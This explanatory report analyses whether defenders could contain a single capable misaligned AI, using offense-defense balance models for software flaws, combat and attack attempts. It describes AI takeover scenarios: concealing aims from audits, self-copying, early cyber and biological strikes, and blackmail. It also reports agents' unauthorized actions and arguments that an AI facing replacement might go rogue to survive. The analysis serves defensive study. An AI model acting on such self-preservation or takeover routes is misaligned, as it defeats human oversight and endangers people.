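# Can AI Defenders Hold Against One Capable Misaligned AI? The Offense-Defense Balance in Software, Biology and Persuasion

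## The contest between one hostile AI and many defenders

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Most AI safety research tries to keep such a system from being built or from leaving the laboratory. A smaller body of work assumes that this has failed and that a capable, hostile AI is at large. The problem is then whether people, helped by AI systems that still follow instructions, can hold out against it when some attacks might need to succeed only once.

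Barten and Martin (2025) took up this question in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a long forum post written partly with the help of AI. They concluded that the balance is uncertain, so a world with many AI systems could face an existential threat even after alignment is solved. The idea of setting AI against AI has since reached the business press, in Bomey and Sabin's (2026) Axios piece *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*. Part of its appeal is that it would cover more than misalignment. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another forum post, points out that a defense able to stop a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) at the moment it tries to do harm would also stop one sent by a rogue state or a single company. Alignment alone would not, because an owner could use a faithfully obedient AI as a weapon.

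Experts disagree about how likely such a contest is. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that forty percent of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

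### What the contest assumes

The attacker is a single misaligned AI, including all its copies as long as they act toward the same goal. The defenders are people, institutions and defender AIs, which are AI systems that work for the human side. They have to guard the attack surface, which is every point where the attacker could strike, such as an unpatched server, a laboratory that makes DNA to order, or an official who reads messages from strangers.

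Counting a thousand copies as one attacker favors the attacker, because copies with different tasks and histories might drift apart. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on how to tell one AI agent from another, notes that AIs would also have to deal with misaligned subagents. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete key steps in spreading by copying themselves, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. However, one model in a laboratory study had copied what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. The evidence has changed since February. Four laboratories disclosed roughly thirty cases of unauthorized action by their agents between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Laurmaa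 recounts in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that in one of these cases, hundreds of agents coordinated through a makeshift message board.

The scenario assumes that the defender AIs are aligned and uncorrupted. This assumption favors the defense considerably and may be the least realistic part of the scenario. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents an attack that turns popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against users who use them for defense. But dropping the assumption would change the question to whether anyone can trust any AI.

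In this contest, the attacker and defender AIs also have similar capability. An attacker far ahead of everyone else would win almost by definition, and one far behind would lose. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, objected that the kind of defenses they discuss may work against an AI of roughly human ability but not against one that can invent and strategize at a truly superhuman level. He expects these defenses to provide months to years of improved safety. If he is right, the contest describes a temporary period, and what comes after it is a separate problem.

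Finally, humans start out in control of the world, including its governments, armies, data centers and power stations. How much of that control they still have when the attacker strikes openly depends on how long it has already been at work.

### What counts as a win for the attacker

"The attacker wins" can mean that the AI causes one damaging incident, such as disabling a hospital network for several days. It can also mean a catastrophe from which society recovers, such as a pandemic that kills millions of people but leaves governments and science functioning. At worst, it means that humans permanently lose control of their future or die out.

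*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws roughly the same lines. It distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, and classifies an event by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Deviation ends at a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government threshold for when a cyberattack on data counts as a national-level event. Strict loss of control covers events as severe and permanent as human extinction. The playbook leaves out lasting human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain. In a contest with a hostile AI, disempowerment belongs next to extinction because people get no second attempt after either.

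In this account, persistence includes both the difficulty of keeping the AI from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of halting the process it has already started. The distinction matters because defenders could switch off every copy of the attacker and still face an epidemic. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate a dollar cost for only 12 of them, ranging from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Their measure of persistence is cruder than the concept because they used the same dollar estimate for it as for severity, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief. All 12 scenarios also lie far above the $1.4 billion line, so this literature offers little concrete detail about ordinary damaging incidents.

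Whether defenders can hold therefore depends on what they are trying to prevent. If one damaging incident counts as defeat, they have already lost, because human criminals cause such incidents constantly and nobody expects to stop every one. To prevent a catastrophe, defenders must catch and contain an attack before it spreads too far. To cause a permanent loss of control, the attacker must also defeat whatever the survivors try afterwards, which is much harder than succeeding the first time.

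### A slow takeover and an early strike

Barten and Martin describe two ways an attack might come. In a slow takeover, developers have released the AI and it does its work well. Companies, and perhaps governments and armed forces, come to depend on it while it conceals its aims from audits. It uses its position to gain control of physical resources, possibly by directing the construction of automated factories. Once entrenched, it attacks with tailored biological agents or large robotic forces and disables human military command at the same time.

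Researchers often distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition and trust in the systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates this distinction. A slow takeover has elements of both, since people give up control willingly for most of it and the AI's opposition becomes visible only at the end.

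Barten and Martin invent a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 to show how defenders might interrupt a slow takeover. It passes its alignment tests, plants spare copies of itself under the pretext of fault tolerance, and exploits small flaws in the control systems of partner warehouses. Security monitors then detect unusual encrypted traffic, other monitors detect computing use that does not fit a logistics program, and operators isolate the servers. The story helps show where a slow takeover might leave traces, but it is not evidence that anyone would find them, because Barten and Martin invented the detection too. A patient attacker would also look for actions that leave fewer traces.

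A less capable AI could carry out the early strike, called a "blitz". It may be superhuman at hacking, or just much faster than people, and about as good as a human at long-term planning. The strike starts inside the laboratory, during development or shortly afterwards. It does not rely on the AI having any position in society, but it has to use weaknesses that already exist. The AI could, for example, launch cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, sabotage industrial equipment as Stuxnet did (the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges), make known pathogens, or blackmail people on a large scale. Its immediate aim would be to create disorder in which it could survive and gather resources, partly by paying or extorting people to carry out tasks.

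Barten and Martin argue that a misaligned AI might act before it was nearly sure of winning, contrary to a common objection to this scenario. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it, they say, has little to lose by trying. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that a model due for replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". The AI might also overrate its chances, or have a goal that falls well short of taking over the world. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* explains that the AI could not safely leave the matter to its successor without first solving the alignment problem in secret, to be sure that the successor kept its goals. Human fear could also lead the AI to act early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a security dilemma in which people fear that the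 AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates a shutdown, and both have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

These arguments make an early strike plausible but don't show that it is likely, and most of them depend on the AI planning for its own survival or the survival of its goals. Defenders would probably rather face an early strike than a slow takeover. An AI that attacks early has less to attack with, and people would at least learn about the threat from a failed attempt. A slow takeover leaves more time for detection, but by the end the attacker may be running many of the systems defenders would need to respond.

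### How the attacker differs from a human one

Most of what people know about defense comes from dealing with human attackers, and a hostile AI would differ from them. It works at machine speed and does not tire. A criminal gang has to recruit and train its members, any of whom may talk to the police, but an AI that can copy itself gains trained accomplices as fast as it finds computers to run them. It can wait for years if nobody replaces it. The police cannot arrest it, and if they seize one machine, the copies on other machines carry on. But it needs computers and electricity, and its copies need a network to act together.

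This dependence is hard to exploit once the AI has spread. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI already distributed around the world. Nuclear detonations in space could damage electronics through an electromagnetic pulse, but Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 of them to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Even then, ordinary buildings would shield many devices, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack. Shutting down the internet would cut off essential services and would probably be incomplete. Defender AIs that hunt down the rogue one are still speculative and could get out of control themselves. People and defender AIs need the same electricity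 and networks as the rogue AI, so cutting them makes sense only if it harms the attacker more than the defenders.

### What the law costs defenders and what it gives them

A hostile AI can break into servers, steal money from hacked accounts, and use it to hire people. Barten and Martin argue, however, that a defender AI has to stay within the law in practice, because it acts for people and organizations who are liable if they break it. Its limits depend on who operates it. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but may have few legal options outside them. An AI police force would have wider powers, though only on its own state's territory and only after someone has broken a law. An army or a secret service can act abroad, at the risk of escalation or war. An AI that takes over the functions of a state would have the most freedom, and would be the most dangerous if it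 turned out to be misaligned.

This arrangement has gaps. If an attacker could gain power by legal persuasion alone, the police would have no grounds to intervene. An attacker's owner who sees the danger can give defenders permission to stop the system, but an owner who thinks it harmless or wants it to succeed will refuse. Legislators could loosen the rules for defender AIs, but Barten and Martin warn that this could itself threaten citizens or reduce their quality of life.

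In return, those who stay within the law can have money, staff, public channels of communication, credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. They might also have allies among other AIs. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity, the "A-corp", through which AI agents would hold assets. It argues that many such entities would have their own reasons to stop a rogue AI, because they would all profit from trade and order. This would require legal reform and AIs that value what the legal order offers them.

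Defenders with a right to cooperation may also not get it in time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a massive cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also noted that the government would need AI expertise from private laboratories and information from the owners of the affected networks. Such an exercise records what the players thought and cannot predict how a real attack would go, but it does identify work that defenders could do beforehand. Legal limits mostly affect pursuit, which means entering other people's systems to remove the attacker. Defenders can already legally repair their own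 software, prepare vaccines and warn the public.

### Three domains in which one success might be enough

Software, biology and persuasion are the hard cases because a single success in any of them might decide the contest. Barten and Martin generalize this possibility as their "single domain theorem". A zero-day, a software flaw known to the attacker but not to the software's maintainers, may give the attacker access to every machine running the same program before anyone can fix it. An engineered pathogen keeps spreading from person to person after one release, whether or not the AI that designed it is still running. In persuasion, the attacker may need to convince only one person, if that person has the right password, laboratory or command. Barten and Martin judge that biology currently favors the attacker strongly and software moderately, and they are unsure about persuasion. They call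 these ratings speculative and give no measurements.

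## What an offense-defense balance is and how it is measured

An offense-defense balance is how easy a given kind of attack is to carry out compared with how easy it is to stop. Barten and Martin's ratings of the three domains are claims about this balance. The term comes from the study of war between states, where scholars have argued for almost fifty years about how to define it and whether anyone can measure it. Their definitions only partly apply to a contest with a hostile AI, but they help clarify what a claim like "biology favors the attacker" would have to mean.

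### From conquest to cost ratios

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea of an offense-defense balance its modern form in a 1978 article on the security dilemma between states. He argued that the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because each state then has more to fear from the others and more reason to attack before they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that Jervis described the relative ease of attack and defense both by how much each side gets for what it invests and by the advantage of striking first. Most later writers kept only the comparison of investments. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, proposed treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do the same.

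This choice matters when the attacker is a hostile AI. Defenders might be able to stop every attack they are ready for, at low cost, and still lose to an AI that strikes inside the laboratory before anyone is ready. A comparison of investments would still show a balance in the defenders' favor.

In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones, the editor of *International Security*, defined the offense-defense balance as the amount an attacking state must spend to win, divided by the amount the defender has spent. If the attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann preferred to divide the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

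Garfinkel and Dafoe point out a difference between these similar definitions. Lynn-Jones's wording implies that one ratio holds at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what the defender has deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more. Both definitions also treat success as all or nothing and assume that spending alone decides it. These simplifications are tolerable for the conquest of a province but work badly for an attack on another country's power grid, where the damage comes in degrees and depends partly on luck.

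### Why there is no single balance

Some critics of the whole approach say that weapons can't be sorted into offensive and defensive ones. Others say that leaders misjudge the balance, or that other factors explain wars better. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera counted technology, military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy as parts of the balance. His critics replied that this is so broad that his main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, becomes true by definition. Glaser and Kaufmann thought that critics exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure, but their own definition was criticized for confusing the balance with the power and skill of the two sides.

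The same confusion could arise with AI if the two sides' systems were not similarly capable, since a win by the better AI would be weak evidence of whether attack is easier than defense.

In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), Lynn-Jones reviewed this debate after a conference of its main participants. He found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but he advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" offense-defense balance. Different balances may exist for the whole world, a region and a pair of states. Garfinkel and Dafoe go further and define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They observe that most accounts of how "the" balance has shifted over the centuries are really about European states trying to take each other's territory.

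The offense-defense balance against a misaligned AI can change with the AI's objective, the domain and the actors involved. Causing one damaging incident is much easier than gaining permanent control, even if the AI uses the same methods for both. An AI may break into servers easily but struggle to make a pathogen. The same attacker is much more likely to succeed against a small clinic that runs old software than against a large cloud provider. A single rating for "software" or "biology" averages over these differences, so it understates the advantage of an attacker that can choose its target.

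### Attack success as a function of investment

Garfinkel and Dafoe, who were then researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, start from a fuller description of a conflict and derive measures of the balance from it. They take A to be the attacker's investment, D the defender's investment and S the success of the attack. A function F then gives the success the attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

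E[S] = F(A, D)

Economists call this kind of function a contest success function. Success can be partial and can depend on chance, because E[S] is an average over possible outcomes.

An analyst has to choose what A, D and S stand for. S could be the area of captured territory, its economic value, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. The investments A and D could be resources such as dollars, capabilities such as armored divisions, or the welfare each side gives up in order to fight. Dollars are easy to count but would be misleading for an AI that runs on hacked computers, because its attack costs very little money. In that case, a better measure would be each side's capability, such as how many software flaws it can find in a week.

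From F, Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance. The ratio-for-success starts from a level of success s and compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that lets the attacker expect s:

Rₛ(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

A higher value means an easier attack. If the defender has invested 10 and the attacker needs only 2 to reach s, the ratio is 5. This is the inverse of Lynn-Jones's ratio, in which a high value means that attacking is expensive.

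The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, fixes the ratio of investments instead. It gives the success the attacker can expect when the defender invests r times as much:

Fᵣ(D) = F(D/r, D)

The ratio r is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's, so at r = 10 the defender invests ten times as much. Many companies, governments and defender AIs working against one attacker might achieve a high r if they pool their work, although much of that work will duplicate what others have already found.

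Both measures depend on D, so the balance may shift as investments grow, even if the technology and the ratio of the two sides' investments stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this scaling. Scaling is offensive when growth in investments makes attacks easier and defensive when growth makes them harder. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

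A border wall shows how this can happen. A wall along half the border is of little use, because an attacker can go around it. Building the other half costs about as much as the first but far more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line ended before the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and in 1940 the German army went around it.

### How the number of zero-days rises and falls

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws is the part of their work most relevant to AI. In this model, the attacker is any party looking for zero-days in a system, and the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing the system's flaws, treated as one party. Both search for flaws. A flaw becomes a zero-day if only the attacker finds it, but counts as fixed if the defender finds it too.

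Let N be the number of flaws in the system, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, because it cannot find more than there are. The defender misses N − min(N, D) of them. If the two sides search independently, the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender has missed is the same as the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is therefore:

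E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table below shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column is a further calculation from the same assumptions, for the case where the number of flaws each side finds exactly equals its effort.

| Effort of each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
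| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost every flaw it finds. As both work harder, the number of usable flaws grows until each side finds half of the ten. After that, the defender also finds more and more of the flaws the attacker finds, so the number of usable flaws falls, reaching zero when the defender has found all ten.

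The ratio-for-success for one expected zero-day rises and falls in the same way. The attacker needs an effort of about 1.1 against a defender at effort 1. Against a defender at effort 5, the attacker needs an effort of 2, so each unit of attack offsets two and a half units of defense. Against a defender at effort 9, the attacker needs an effort of 10, which means finding every flaw in the system. No amount of effort is enough against a defender at effort 10.

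The last two columns of the table lead to different conclusions about whether the balance favors the defender at effort 9, depending on how much harm one zero-day can do. If harm grows with the number of zero-days, going from effort 5 to effort 9 helps defenders a lot, because it cuts the attacker's expected number of zero-days by almost two thirds. If a single zero-day is enough for a catastrophe, the same work lowers the attacker's chance of getting one only from 99.6 to 90 percent, and nearly all the benefit comes from eliminating the last flaw.

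The expected number of zero-days also changes when the two sides put in unequal effort. If the defenders' effort is at 9 and the attacker's is only at 1, the attacker can expect 0.1 zero-days. If the attacker puts in twice as much effort as the defenders, it can expect five when they are at 5 and one when they are at 9. When the defenders are at 10, they have found everything, so the attacker can expect none however hard it searches.

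Even a defender who finds most of the flaws in a large program may leave it poorly protected. If a program has a thousand flaws and the attacker and defender each independently find 90 percent of them, the expected number of zero-days, flaws the attacker found and the defender missed, is 90.

### What the model assumes about software

The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides find flaws independently, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and effort pays off at a constant rate until no flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions leave the basic mechanism in place. But these changes can shift the point at which defenders begin to gain, or prevent defenders from ever reaching it.

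Correlated discovery favors the defender. In the extreme case, both sides use the same tool and find the same flaws in the same order. If they also put in equal effort, the attacker gets no zero-days, however large that effort is, because the defender finds each flaw at the same time. But an attacker that puts in slightly more effort gets the flaws the defender has not reached yet. At effort 6 against the defender's 5, it has one zero-day, compared with three if the discoveries were unrelated.

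How often human attackers and defenders find the same software flaws is uncertain. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found any given flaw that a defender finds, so defenders' searches do little to remove the flaws attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a 2017 RAND study that supports him but doesn't settle the question. Their model matches Rescorla's argument when search effort is low, but at high effort overlap becomes unavoidable even if each side searches at random.

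They suggest that highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than people using their own methods do. If so, AI would raise the effort on both sides, which at first helps the attacker, but also increase the overlap between the flaws each side finds, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, and only data on the flaws that current AI tools find can show which effect is larger. A hostile AI would have a reason to avoid the tools and methods that defenders use, since it can only exploit flaws they miss.

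New flaws are a more serious problem for the defender. Programmers keep adding them as they change software, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run prediction requires that defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than new ones appear. If developers use AI to write much more code of the same quality, the number of flaws grows along with the ability to find them. Diminishing returns also delay the turning point, because the last flaws take the most effort to find, and those are the ones that matter if an attacker needs only one zero-day.

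Two more simplifications favor the defender. A flaw counts as harmless once a defender knows of it, although in practice someone has to write a patch and users have to install it. The conflict also has only one round, in which both sides apply all their effort. In a real contest, an attacker can use a zero-day in the first week, well before the defenders have put in enough effort to find it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they say they have not explored this in depth.

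### When growing investment favors the defender

The same pattern appears in a second model, of ground war, in which an attacker tries to break through a defended line without revealing where it will strike. The defender spreads its troops evenly, and the attacker concentrates its own at as few points as it can. Only so many troops fit at one point, and the attacker needs some multiple of the defender's local strength to break through. The military rule of thumb for this multiple is three to one.

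In a simple example, two equal armies fight along a line of ten points, and each side can fit at most one unit of troops at a point. The defender spreads its troops evenly, and the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one at a point to break through. If each army has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 in the fighting, and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through, and with four units, 0.8 do. With five units, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

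Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings of 1944 to illustrate how growing forces on both sides can first help the attacker and then the defender. The Allies misled the German army about where they would land, so it had to guard many stretches of coast. If both sides had had much smaller forces, the Allies might have been unable to land an army large enough to achieve anything on the mainland. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held every plausible landing site more comfortably. An older and far more detailed model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same pattern.

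Garfinkel and Dafoe explain what the two cases share by describing an attack surface made up of separate points, or attack vectors. Each side's investments cover some of these points to varying degrees. The two sides' coverage of a point determines how far the attack succeeds there, and these local successes add up to the success of the whole attack. Four conditions are together sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling, though none is necessary.

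Under local defense superiority, an attack at a point fails if the defender covers that point fully. For example, an attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has fixed, however well the attacker knows it. Defensive saturation means that the defender covers every point fully above some level of investment. Gap exploitation means that at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender at one or more points, and can succeed there. Aggregative success means that the attack as a whole has some real success if it succeeds at even one point, and fails otherwise.

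The pattern follows from these conditions. With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. As investments grow, gaps open in the defense, and a single gap is enough for some success. Once investments are large enough for the defender to cover everything, every local attack fails, and so does the attack as a whole.

Under aggregative success, an attacker needs only one hole. The defender can still win if enough investment closes every hole, so whether defenders can hold in a given domain depends heavily on this condition, called defensive saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and attacks that deceive people, such as phishing, for later work, so their result does not yet cover two of the three domains in which one success might decide the contest. Saturation is also the first condition to doubt in both, because a defender cannot list every possible pathogen or every way of winning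 someone's trust. A defense that works without such a list would avoid this problem.

### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defense is a case in which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to help only the attacker. An attacker fires A missiles at a warship, and the ship fires D interceptors, spread evenly over the incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a probability Q of hitting the ship. A standard model gives the expected number of hits:

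E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a ship's interceptors work half the time and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred would produce fifty. Using two interceptors for every missile would halve these numbers, but hits would still grow in proportion to the number of missiles.

Three of the four conditions hold here. An intercepted missile does no harm, inaccurate interceptors leave gaps, and a single missile can damage the ship. The fourth, saturation, is doubtful. The ship would need enough interceptors in the air to block every path a missile could take, and long before that they would get in each other's way or destroy one another. A ship can also carry only a limited number of missiles.

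In a drone swarm attack, the attacker sends many cheap armed drones toward a target, and the defender sends up its own drones to destroy them. Defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers one after another, so they might fill the airspace around a target in a way that interceptors cannot. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible, though far from certain, that larger swarms would first help the attacker and eventually the defender. This applies only if drones are the main defense against drones, because the number of defending drones matters less if guns destroy most of the attacking drones. The analysis was speculative when they published it in 2019, since the known military swarm projects used unarmed drones.

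The comparison shows that cheap production does not always favor the same side. Technology can change a balance by creating a new form of conflict or by changing how an existing one works, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. It can also change the balance just by raising investment on both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe think scholars have neglected this last effect and expect AI to make it more important, because extra copies of a program cost little to run. For defenders facing an AI that can copy itself, which side gains as investment grows may therefore matter more than which side has the advantage at today's level.

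### Does the balance ever change much?

Maxwell Tabarrok drew a more reassuring lesson from history in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023). His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per capita worldwide since 1400. The death rate varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. He made the same point about computer security, where attacks have remained a nuisance through decades of enormous growth in computing power. He suggested that the balance may be stable because every attacker is also a defender. Conquerors have to hold the territory they take, and hackers have to secure their own machines, so a technology that makes attacks easier also makes its users easier to attack. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to show why it differs from earlier technologies.

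O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that the lack of a trend suggests some stability, but denies that deaths in war measure the balance. Very different balances could produce the same death rate, because easier attacks may cause more wars, while strong defenses may make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better indicator, and they suggest that the balance has been less stable. Four states now control about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago held far less than 1 percent.

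There is also a theoretical reason not to infer the balance from the amount of harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As the offensive advantage grows, the states' welfare first falls and then rises. They are best off when defense has a large advantage, because they can then deter attacks with few weapons. The result depends on both sides being states with something to lose, and it may not apply to an AI that expects its developers to shut it down anyway.

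O'Keefe's more important objection is that a stable average would not rule out a permanent takeover. A society wiped out by a stronger neighbor gains nothing if the conqueror later reaches its own limits. An AI would need an advantage only once, for long enough to make its control permanent, and a short-lived advantage would give it a reason to hurry. A swing large enough to allow this would end the record, because nobody would be left to add to it. Six centuries without a permanent catastrophe are therefore weaker evidence of safety than six centuries of data on some smaller risk would be.

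Tabarrok's explanation for the stability also applies poorly to an AI. States have to prepare for their enemies to copy their weapons. An AI may not have to, because people have weaknesses it does not share. O'Keefe's deliberately crude example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed living spaces, while the AI would hardly be affected if it no longer needed human labor to keep its machines running. An AI might also keep its weapons secret, build weapons that people cannot operate, or win before anyone could copy them. But while the AI depends on human workers, some of Tabarrok's argument still applies, because a pandemic that shut down the power stations would also stop the AI.

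One trend in the graph worries O'Keefe. It shows no wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several per century afterwards. A reader objected that this may reflect the size of the states involved more than the power of their weapons. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but had little effect on the worldwide death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. O'Keefe called this a good point. He had already conceded that past wars have only barely killed more than 1 percent of humanity, and that on this evidence a war that kills nearly everyone should still seem unlikely.

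The historical record is evidence against assuming that every new technology will let attackers win. When a new weapon threatens something valuable, defenders will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the expected loss. This is a good reason to expect large swings in the balance to be temporary, but countermeasures take time to develop and deploy. A graph of past wars cannot show how large a swing AI could cause, or whether defenders could respond before the damage became permanent.

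## The argument that an attacker needs only one success

According to the one-success argument, defense must eventually fail because the attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender every time. After its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told her that it had to be lucky only once, while she would always have to be lucky. Barten and Martin call this the "many-to-one" problem and think it has often given attackers the advantage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists it among nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict, along with nine for a defensive one.

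For a hostile AI, the argument has four premises:

- There are many points at which the AI can attack.
- Each attempt has some chance of success.
- The AI can keep trying.
- One success is enough.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 percent per attempt, this chance is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. If defenders reduce the chance per attempt to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to 9.5 percent, but it is 63 percent again after 1,000 attempts. An AI that can make ten times as many attempts therefore cancels the improvement.

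This calculation requires that each attempt have some chance of success and that the chance not shrink too fast. If the first attempt has a 1 percent chance and defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding stays just below 2 percent, however many times it tries.

An attacker that eventually succeeds may do so too late to benefit. An attacker that tries once a month, with a 1 percent chance each time, has a 21 percent chance of succeeding at least once within two years. Lohn points out that defenders may need only a few successes if these delay the attacker until a crisis has passed.

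### Many points to defend

Having to defend everything is also a disadvantage in models where both sides choose where to use their resources. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero even if defending each front is easier than attacking it. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes gives up without a fight.

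Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give exact numbers for a similar contest. It belongs to a family called Colonel Blotto games, in which two players divide limited budgets among several contests and the higher bid wins each one. Let X be the defender's budget, Y the attacker's, and n the number of vulnerable points. Each side may vary its total spending as long as it keeps to its budget on average. If both play as well as they can, the defender holds every point with probability:

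X / (2nY) if X < nY

1 − nY / (2X) if X ≥ nY

The attacker puts its whole budget on one vulnerable point chosen at random, while the defender has to protect all of them equally. With ten points and equal budgets, the defender therefore has a 5 percent chance of stopping the attack. It needs ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance and fifty times for a 90 percent chance. Doubling the number of points would double both requirements.

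The game assumes that spending at one point protects only that point, which is true of guards but mostly false of software, because a patch, once written, can be copied to a million machines with very little effort. Lohn notes that defenders quickly share what they learn about an attack on one system, often automatically. The relevant n is then closer to the number of different flaws than to the number of machines. An attacker in the game can also take any point by spending more there than the defender does, whereas a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The disadvantage is therefore much smaller for flaws that defenders can repair permanently than for people and buildings they must keep guarding.

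### What a failed attempt costs the attacker

A failed attempt can expose the attacker. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure defenders catch the attacker and stop it for good with probability q. Let P be the probability that it ever succeeds. It may succeed at once, with probability p. It may also fail and escape, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), which puts it back where it started. So:

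P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

Solving for P gives:

P = p / (p + q − pq)

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or q for a hostile AI.

| Chance that defenders stop the attacker after a failure (q) | Chance of ever succeeding at p = 1% | Chance of ever succeeding at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 36% |
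| 50% | 2.0% | 18% |

At p = 1% and q = 20%, the attacker gets about five attempts on average, so its chance of ever succeeding is only about five times its chance on a single attempt. Defenders can do well without catching every failure, as long as q is much larger than p.

For a human burglar, q is the chance of arrest, but catching one copy of an AI leaves the others running. Suppose a hundred copies attack separately and the loss of one does not affect the rest. If p = 1%, the chance that at least one ever succeeds is 99% when q = 20% and 86% when q = 50%.

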